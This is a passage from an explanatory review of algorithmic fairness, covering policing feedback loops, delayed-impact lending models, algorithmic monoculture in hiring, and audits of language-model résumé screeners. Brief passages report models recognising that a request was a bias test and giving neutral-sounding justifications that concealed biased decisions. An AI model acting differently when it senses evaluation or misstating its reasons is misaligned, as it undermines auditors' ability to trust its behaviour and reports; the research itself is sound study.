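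The correction removes the effect of where officers go, but not of what they do there. If officers stopped more people per visit in North and so found 12 crimes per 100 visits, compared with 10 in South, the corrected software would estimate more crime in North even if the true rates were equal.

A loop like this can produce a lopsided result from accurate starting data. Ferrara (2026) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that networks can do the same. For example, a route planner that optimises traffic flow across a city can take passing trade away from one neighbourhood's shops even when its data is accurate.

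### When a fairness rule harms the group it favours

Lending decisions also change the people they are about, since a loan can improve a borrower's finances or ruin them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness rules leave disadvantaged groups better off once this happens. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If the chance of repayment is $p$, the expected change is

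$$\Delta = 75p - 150(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank will lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Someone with a 70% chance would benefit on average from a loan that the bank refuses to make.

Suppose the bank has 900 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small, poorer one. In the large group, 80% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. In the small group, 20% have a 90% chance, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one. A demographic parity rule would make it lend to both at the same rate. Because most of its profit comes from the large group, the bank would then make the most profit by continuing to lend to 80% of that group and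 raising the small group's rate to match.

| Loans to the small group | Who receives them | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | Everyone with a 90% chance of repaying | +10.5 |
| 50 | Also everyone with a 70% chance | +12.75 |
| 80 (equal lending rates) | Also 30 people with a 40% chance | −5.25 |

Some extra lending helps the group, but equalizing lending rates requires so much of it that the group ends up worse off than if the bank had ignored fairness. Liu and colleagues call the relation between the lending rate and the group's average change the outcome curve, and prove that it rises to a peak and then falls.

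Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and equal rates did not lower the average. Requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay caused no decline in either case, but they found other settings in which this rule does harm and equal lending rates help.

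This result depends on three assumptions, so it is not a general case against fairness rules. The first is that the bank knows how likely each applicant is to repay. If the bank underestimates this for the poorer group, which is what people usually mean by a biased model, it lends that group too little. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are then more likely to help. The second assumption is that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. The third is that the bank never profits from a loan that hurts the borrower on average. This is why the bank's own choice never lowers a group's average score in the model, but the assumption might not hold for a lender that makes its money from late fees.

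Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would make 50 loans to the small group, and the extra 30 would cost it the profit on about 15 good loans. Their approach requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for cases in which nobody knows that relationship in advance, as long as the institution can measure the later effects. *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact as one instance of a wider phenomenon, in which predictions change the population they are about.

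### Changing the penalty instead of the cut-off

The damage in the lending example depends on how severely a default affects the borrower, which policy determines. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, built a similar model of mortgages in which that penalty can change. They consider a better-off group with more people above any given chance of repayment than a worse-off group has. Under certain conditions, any single cut-off for both groups will either perpetuate the gap or narrow it by harming the better-off group without helping the worse-off group.

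Reducing the penalty for default can make the same loans raise a group's average score instead of lowering it, which moving the cut-off cannot do. In the lending example, if a default took 75 points off a borrower's score instead of 150, lending to 80 people in the small group would raise its average score by 16.5 points rather than lower it by 5.25. Zhang and Hosoi suggest reducing the drop in credit score after a single late payment, or letting more borrowers postpone payments during a crisis.

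Zhang and Hosoi tested the idea on Massachusetts mortgage data. They trained a model of late payment on loans owned by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, and used it to estimate risk for 2021 applicants. White applicants had better estimated chances of repayment across the whole distribution. When a late payment did more harm than a timely payment did good, and policymakers could greatly reduce that harm, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. The estimates are crude because the model used only a few features and counted a single late payment as failure. They also leave out people who never applied because they couldn't afford a home, so they probably understate the racial gap. Still, the analysis is a workable version of Kasirzadeh's complaint about the fair loan, because it identifies something outside the algorithm that a government could change.

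### How a better algorithm can produce worse hiring

The loops described so far operate within one institution. Errors can also spread because many institutions rely on the same or similar algorithms, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Reliance on different algorithms is called polyculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

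Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to whichever firm employs them. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. If both buy, they receive the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

Every ranking may contain mistakes. In the Mallows model, one of the models of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of a ranking $\pi$ is

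$$\Pr[\pi] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\phi^{-d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, $\phi$ is the accuracy of whoever made the ranking, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\phi$ is 2 for the firms and 2.2 for the algorithm. For the firms, each extra pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the six possible rankings have probabilities of 8/21, 4/21, 4/21, 2/21, 2/21 and 1/21. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60%.

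Working through every combination gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm buys the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks for itself | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| This firm buys the algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each firm is better off buying the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and get 0.619 each. They would have got 0.621 each if both had kept to their own judgement.

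This happens because separate rankings give candidates a second chance. If both firms use one list, whoever is at the bottom cannot get a job. If the firms rank separately and the first overlooks the best candidate, the second will often notice that candidate. The best candidate goes without a job 12.4% of the time when the firms share the algorithm, and 11.6% of the time when they use their own, less accurate rankings.

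The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, and it would disappear if the algorithm's accuracy were 2.25 instead of 2.2. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, some algorithm causes this kind of loss for any level of human accuracy, but they don't prove that real algorithms fall within the range of accuracy where it occurs. In one of their own examples, which uses a different model of error, the loss is about 4%. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

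Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that the damage is limited. In a more general version of the model, firms that each choose freely achieve at least half the best possible total quality. They describe this as close to optimal. The result rules out a collapse, but a loss of up to half would still be serious if it occurred.

With many firms, the advantage of separate judgement can be much larger. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, assume that each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if any firm scores them above a common cut-off. If extreme errors are rare and there are enough firms, nearly everyone gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck makes little difference and the best applicants get the jobs. Under monoculture, each applicant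 has a single score, so an unlucky error counts against them at every firm.

However, Peng and Garg also find that monoculture has an advantage for applicants. Anyone whose score is high enough for one firm is acceptable to all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their first-choice firm. Monoculture also gives less of an advantage to people who can afford to send many applications. US college applicants who submitted 15 or more were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Peng and Garg note that their results do not address whether monoculture spreads racial or socioeconomic bias.

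### The case against systemic rejection

An employer that rejected everyone whose surname began with M would be acting arbitrarily, but those applicants could work elsewhere. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are not usually a moral concern in themselves, but become one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. The same person may then be shut out of one opportunity after another for no good reason. This can happen to people who belong to no disadvantaged group, so comparing selection rates between groups could miss it.

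Creel has since developed the argument in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarise and reject in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. She relies on contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people under it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement if an alternative that imposed little burden would reduce the number of people in that position, rather than just change who is in it. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to add randomness to their screening.

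Suppose the same 100 people apply to ten firms, which all use the same software to pass the top 20 applicants to a recruiter. No recruiter at any firm considers the other 80. Now suppose each firm instead passes the top 10 to its recruiter and draws another 10 from the remaining 90 by its own lottery. Each of those 90 people has a one in nine chance at each firm, and a 69% chance of being considered by at least one recruiter. The number of applicants whom no recruiter considers falls from 80 to about 28 on average.

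Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets a job. If each of the ten firms has one vacancy, 90 people go without a job with or without a lottery. They admit that getting past the software might give an applicant encouragement or interview practice, and that being considered by a human might be valuable in itself, but they think the benefit is usually small for someone who is not hired. This seems too quick if the software is biased, because a recruiter who reads a good application that the software ranked low may hire that person. The lottery can therefore change who gets the jobs even though it doesn't create any.

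Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether fairness requires giving everyone some chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have claims of different strength to a good that cannot be divided, their chances of getting it should be in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, and argue that it wouldn't settle the matter even if it were true. If two people deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first for certain would be closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good reply to the claim that any lottery is fairer than none, but a lottery could be weighted by the strength of people's claims.

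### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan's main argument is that monoculture does not leave more people jobless, because it doesn't change the number of jobs. Peng and Garg had made the same observation. Even if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant whom one firm rejects can still be hired by another. Once one firm has hired the top applicant on the shared list, the next firm hires the runner-up.

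They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. Suppose nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

Under monoculture, C is jobless in two of the six possible rankings, the ones that put C last (A, B, C and B, A, C), a probability of one third.

Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C can be jobless in the following ways:

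- Firm 1 puts A first, which it does in two rankings, and Firm 2 puts B above C, which it does in three. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.
- Firm 1 puts B first, in two rankings, and Firm 2 puts A above C, in three. This gives another 6.

C is therefore jobless in 12 of 36 combinations, again one third. Even after Firm 1 has rejected C, the chance that Firm 2 will too is one half under either system.

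The arithmetic is right, but the result follows from the example's assumptions. One of three candidates must go without a job, and if nothing distinguishes them, each has a one in three chance of being that person. The example refutes the claim that sharing an algorithm must increase systemic rejection, but it doesn't show that real applicants face equal risks, because real software is not equally likely to produce every ranking.

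Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if something is known about the algorithms' biases. Suppose there are two candidates from each of two groups, two firms with one job each, and every available algorithm ranks one group or the other at the bottom. Under monoculture, one group is certain to get no jobs. If each firm picks an algorithm at random, half the time the two will have opposite biases and each group will get a job. But polyculture can also be worse. If every algorithm ranks one member of each group in its top two, a shared ranking always gives each group a job, while two separate rankings might start with different members of the same group, which would then get both jobs.

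Using separate algorithms does not protect a group if they are all biased against it. Audits are needed to determine how similar the biases of real models are.

Critics also worry that monoculture will leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that polyculture can do this too, even if the rankings change completely. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top candidate, so B is left jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is jobless again. If the firms had shared an algorithm that reversed its ranking, the person at the bottom in the first year would have got a job in the second. So either system can exclude people persistently, but the example doesn't show which does so more often.

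### Decisions without a fixed number of places

The argument about jobs doesn't apply to a decision-maker that accepts everyone above a certain score. Suppose two lenders each approve half of all applicants. If they use the same model and cut-off, both refuse the same half. If their decisions are independent, only a quarter of applicants are refused by both. With ten lenders, the share refused by all of them is 50% in the first case and about 0.1% in the second. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this, but say that for hiring it means imagining that polyculture creates more jobs. That is a fair answer for hiring, but how well it applies elsewhere depends on whether the number of places can change.

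| Decision | Number of places | Likely effect of sharing an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Roughly fixed in the short run | Changes who is rejected more than how many |
| College admissions | Roughly fixed | The same |
| Loans | Can grow if more applicants qualify | Can increase the number whom every lender refuses |
| Benefits to which people have a legal right | As many as there are eligible claimants | One error can wrongly exclude any number of people |
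| Fraud flags | As many as exceed a score, up to the number investigators can handle | One error can put many innocent people under suspicion |

Lending is closer to a threshold decision than hiring is. A bank like the one in Liu and colleagues' model lends to anyone who is likely enough to repay, so if its model wrongly scores a thousand good borrowers too low, it doesn't have to replace them with others. Hedden and Raghavan treat loans more like jobs. They argue that monoculture should not exclude more people from credit, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This might be true of a small lender that always lends all it has. Lending in general probably falls between these two cases.

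Claimants usually have only one benefits office to deal with, so polyculture is of little use to them, and a right of appeal would help them more. Staffing can partly limit the effect of a fraud score, since a team that can investigate only 500 cases will choose 500 however many people the software flags. This limit doesn't apply if the agency stops payments automatically.

Even the number of jobs is only approximately fixed. Hedden and Raghavan note that if firms all pursue the same few candidates, some jobs may go unfilled. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because decisions there have a different structure.

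### Information, exploration and ensembles

Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the critics' argument about information. Separate evaluators notice different things, so polyculture will generally choose better candidates than a single algorithm that is about as good as each evaluator it replaces. They think this advantage is smaller in practice than in the models, because real evaluators make similar mistakes. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent.

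Monoculture may also lead to too little exploration. A platform that always recommends whoever looks best on current evidence will never gather the data that would show it has underestimated someone. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler who has bad luck on the best machine may never try it again. They prove that over a long enough period, several groups learning separately are more likely to identify the best option than one group sharing all its information.

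This matters for bias because an institution often has less information about groups it has seldom hired. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, in which an algorithm that favoured candidates it was uncertain about selected a more diverse set of people than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest estimates.

Hiring forces firms to explore somewhat, since they can't all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates and found that polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture. An ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the information of all the separate ones, hired better people than either. In a different simulation with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged every firm's estimates also performed best, with polyculture close behind.

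Ensembles may be hard to build. Combining the judgement of hiring managers at a hundred firms would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan think competition would help, since a firm can gain by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. An ensemble also removes only the errors that differ between its members. The average is correct if one model scores a group ten points too low and another scores it ten points too high, but it is still ten points too low if every model makes the same error. Randomising can give some members of a group that every model underrates a chance that an ensemble would not, but it sometimes means passing over a better candidate.

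### What the models leave open

A model can prove that something is possible. The urn model shows that a biased record can persist even when officers are honest and the areas they patrol have identical crime rates. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that firms can make hiring worse by each choosing the better tool. Models can also show what to measure. For instance, an auditor checking whether the patrol loop is a problem in a given city needs to find out how much of the software's data comes from patrols and how much from residents.

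Mathematical models cannot establish how common or how large these effects are. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, equal lending rates changed from harmful to harmless when the cost of a default rose from four to ten times the bank's profit on a repaid loan, and only a bank's accounts can show which ratio is more realistic. Researchers also need records of actual decisions to determine whether applicants are rejected everywhere more often than chance would predict.

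Most of these models also consider only one route by which a bias spreads. A hiring vendor that retrained its software on the people its customers hired would combine a feedback loop with monoculture. The shared data might help the vendor discover its mistakes sooner, or the software might repeat them at every customer, depending on how often those customers hired people the software had ranked low.

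## Audits of models with matched cases

Researchers were using correspondence audits to measure discrimination in hiring before employers used screening software. In these audits, they send employers fictitious applications that match in everything relevant to the job but differ in a signal of group membership, usually the applicant's name, and compare how many get a reply. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent such applications in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applications with distinctively Black names. Because the researchers assigned the names, differences in qualifications cannot explain the result.

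To audit a language model, researchers have it decide whom to interview, as an employer would. This is much cheaper than writing to employers. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) also use language models to write the matched résumés, because vendors retrain their software too often for anyone to write new ones by hand. If the model judges each application in a separate session, it has no access to the other résumé in the pair, so the two can be identical except for the name. But no real employer is involved, so the researchers have to write the instructions, and a company's own instructions might produce different decisions.

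### A reversal in the direction of racial bias

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

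The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. It gave the two applicants different answers in only 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these it accepted only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black one. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers and checks whether the rest split evenly:

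$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

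Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. The company's 2023 model favoured White names, its 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model had no significant gap. But a single model is weak evidence about a whole generation. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. The evidence that newer models don't favour White names in this kind of test is therefore much stronger than the evidence that older ones did.

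A gap of three percentage points might not count as adverse impact. If a model accepted 20% of Black applicants and 17% of White ones, the impact ratio would be 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. The gap would still be unequal treatment, and Gao and colleagues regard bias in either direction as a failure.

The average gap also understates how often a name changes the answer. The model with the largest gap, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out. Similarly, in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference on average, yet one model scored two otherwise identical IT résumés 55 and 78. Such scattered effects are inaccuracy rather than bias, but they can still keep an applicant from getting an interview.

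### How much the setting matters

Gao and colleagues used the same short prompt throughout. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a more realistic prompt can change the result. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed very little bias in simple tests that included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black and female candidates. The models justified these decisions on neutral-sounding grounds, so reading their written reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

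The wording of a job advertisement can even change the direction of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it used the language of "cultural fit". Telling a model to disregard names and gender may not remove its bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, five models still favoured women after being given that instruction.

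A later audit found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black job applicants got slightly higher ratings, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. List order mattered about as much as any demographic signal, since being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average.

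Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models could tell they were being audited. When four candidates had identical applications except for names signalling different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what such a request was for, they usually described a fairness or bias test. The same thing happened when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the models may have ranked them equal only because the applications were identical. When the applications varied in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a bias test. A side-by-side comparison of identical candidates is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real ones. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting one applicant at a time.

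It isn't clear why Karvonen and Marks found large gaps and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't. The later audit, by Vohra and Ravikiran, used both newer models and minimal prompts without the company details that had produced the gaps. Its applications came from a public benchmark, *AgentFairBench* (2026). Only one practitioner in each field reviewed the benchmark's cases, and *AgentFairBench* says it has not established that a disparity on them would appear in real hiring, lending or triage.

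### When ten models reject the same applicant

A small bias matters more if every employer's model shares it. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether post-training makes models' biases more alike. They compared ten open models, each from a different developer, with their base versions, which have been trained to predict text but not yet post-trained.

Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants and asked whom to interview. One applicant stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions that varied the race (Black or White) and gender (male or female) suggested by the name, and the age (35 or under, or 45 or over) implied by the graduation year. There were 76 occupations, ten sets of applicants for each, eight versions and 20 repetitions, so each model made 121,600 decisions. The varied applicant came first in half the repetitions,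 to cancel out any effect of order.

Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction, and after post-training the penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Changes in racial and gender bias were smaller and came mostly from one or two unusual models. Gao and colleagues could not have detected the age penalty because both applicants in each of their pairs were the same age.

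AllenAI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, which helps show when in training the age penalty grew. It rose from about 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. That stage also did the most to make the model's choices follow applicants' qualifications. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the training stage that makes a model better at screening applicants can also make it more biased.

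Two models may reject the same person because they share a bias or because they both think the other applicant is better. Bone and colleagues separate these by calculating two correlations for each pair of models:

- For shared bias, they take each version's callback rate and subtract the rate for the young White man. They then check whether the two models have similar patterns of differences.
- For other agreement, they average an applicant's callback rate over all eight versions, which removes the effect of race, sex and age. They then check whether the two models favour the same applicants.

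Suppose one model chooses an applicant 80% of the time when the applicant is described as a young White man and 70% of the time when described as an older White man, while another model chooses the same applicant 60% and 50% of the time. Being older lowers the applicant's chances by ten percentage points in both models, but the first model rates the applicant higher overall.

Post-training raised the average correlation by 0.092 for shared bias and by 0.377 for other agreement. Bone and colleagues think the second increase mostly reflects better judgement of merit. How well an applicant's titles, skills and degree matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices and 9.3% in the base models'. Most of the variation is still unexplained, so some of the agreement could be shared mistakes.

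An applicant counts as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models choose that applicant less than half the time. This is slightly looser than requiring rejection by all ten. About 1% of applicants would meet the definition if each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, and about half would if the models always agreed.

| Systemic rejection | Base models | Post-trained models |
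|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Demographic group with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Demographic group with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall increase comes from the models agreeing more about applicants regardless of group. The differences between groups come mainly from age. After post-training, the average rate was 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training increases inequality. The gap between the highest and lowest groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

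Each applicant had a single rival for a single vacancy, and one of the two always won, so the 17.3% figure does not estimate how many job seekers would be shut out of work. Someone who lost to a strong rival under all ten models might beat a weaker one elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan made a similar argument about firms that share an algorithm. The percentage also depends heavily on what the models are asked to do. When Bone and colleagues asked them to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the groups' rates rose from under 1% for the base models to between 47% and 55% after post-training. The direction of the change and the importance of age were the same in both versions, so these findings are more reliable than the percentages.

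The models were also mid-sized, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and small enough to run on one graphics processor. They received short lists of titles and skills rather than full résumés. Employers may well buy products built on larger, closed models, and outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on those because it requires access to the base version.

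### Whether the model can tell who is qualified

As Narayanan pointed out, a useless screener can pass a bias audit. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether a model's decisions are correct as well as equal. They borrow two ideas from psychological testing. A screener has criterion validity if relevant qualifications affect its decisions, and discriminant validity if irrelevant characteristics do not.

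Measuring this requires pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known. Castleman and colleagues started from real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing one to three required qualifications. For discriminant validity, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and sex to the two copies. A valid screener should choose the better of two unequal candidates and decline to choose between two equal ones. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

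| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, and here it almost always declined to choose between equal candidates. But it also declined in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. Gemma 3 12B was good at finding the better candidate, but it usually picked one of two equal candidates instead of declining. When race and sex were explicit, for instance in the name of a professional award, models that picked one of two equal candidates were less likely to pick White men than other candidates.

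Most models did worse when the candidates differed in only one qualification, as applicants for competitive jobs probably often do. In these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate about 90% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini only 50% to 59%. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity was nine percentage points lower on average. The test is also easy, because the better candidate has every qualification the other has and at least one more. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and people may reasonably disagree about who is best.

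Roy and colleagues used the same method to study how the form of the question affects validity. They tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time when limited to yes or no. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two usually chose the weaker one if that came second. Vohra and Ravikiran had found an advantage for candidates listed first, so an employer can't assume which position a model will favor.

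Scores from different models are not directly comparable, because the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that changed models but kept its old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets an interview. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, including its prompt, question format and rules, and not of the language model alone.

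Even a valid screener that treats matched résumés equally can disadvantage a group. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has been out of work for two years. The résumés in a matched pair would either both have the gap or both lack it, so the audit would find no difference by sex. Among real applicants, more women than men may have taken time out to raise children, and the model would then reject more women. Matched pairs are good at detecting direct discrimination, but auditors need data on real applicants to detect indirect discrimination.

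### Whether a model's bias score predicts bias in use

Developers often report a model's score on a general test of bias. Since before chatbots were common, researchers have questioned whether such scores predict how a model behaves in use. Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers, and a standard test measured whether, for example, "he" was closer than "she" to the names of certain occupations. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared scores of this kind with bias in two applications, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. They found that the scores did not correlate with bias in the applications, and recommended testing each application directly.

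Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied models that developers first train on general text and then fine-tune for a task. They found that reducing bias in the general model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data was more promising, although the general model still had some influence. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), however, had reported that reducing bias before fine-tuning could also reduce it in later tasks.

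Some of the disagreement came from how researchers measured bias. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in predicting people's occupations showed almost no correlation when applied to a different dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but with both measures covering the same words. The correlation was now moderate to high for pronouns, but still weak or absent for hate speech.

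*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chatbot models on three short, artificial tests of gender stereotypes and three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English lessons. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than chance would predict. For example, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on every artificial test but on only two of nine realistic comparisons. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories is weak evidence of low bias in English lessons.

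The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. They used the same measure for a model's underlying tendencies and its answers to prompts. For 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model linked the occupation with "he" than with "she". The two sets of figures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested. For other characteristics the correlation varied more, from 0.98 or higher for age to as low as 0.42 for nationality. No instruction they tried reduced bias consistently.

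These results are compatible with those of Lum and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compare occupations within one model, and show that a model that associates nurses with women usually still does so after prompting. This doesn't show which of several models is least biased in use. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the amount of bias stays the same. If prompting halved a model's bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. In fact, a simple prompt reduced the largest model's average bias from 22% to 10%. Both measurements also used the same test sentences, so they are much more alike than a benchmark and an employer's hiring process.

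A bias score is useful as a warning. If a model strongly associates engineers with men, an employer has good reason to check how it treats women who apply for engineering jobs. A good score is weaker evidence, since Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can pass a simple hiring test and fail a more realistic one.

### What to fix in the model and what to test in each use

Some problems are easier to fix in the model than in each customer's use of it. An age penalty that arises in post-training affects every customer whose use brings it out, and instructions against bias have often failed. Individual employers also can't see whether their competitors' software rejects the same people. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run standard audits across firms to measure this overlap.

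Karvonen and Marks offer a way to correct the model itself. They record its internal activity while it processes text about, for example, Black and White people. The average difference between the two gives a direction along which the model represents race. When the model later reads a résumé, they shift its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They found the directions using artificial examples, but the correction also worked on real résumés, usually reducing gaps between groups to below one percentage point and always to below 2.5. One family of models lost up to 3.7% on a test of general knowledge. The correction requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer using a closed model would have to rely on the developer to make it.

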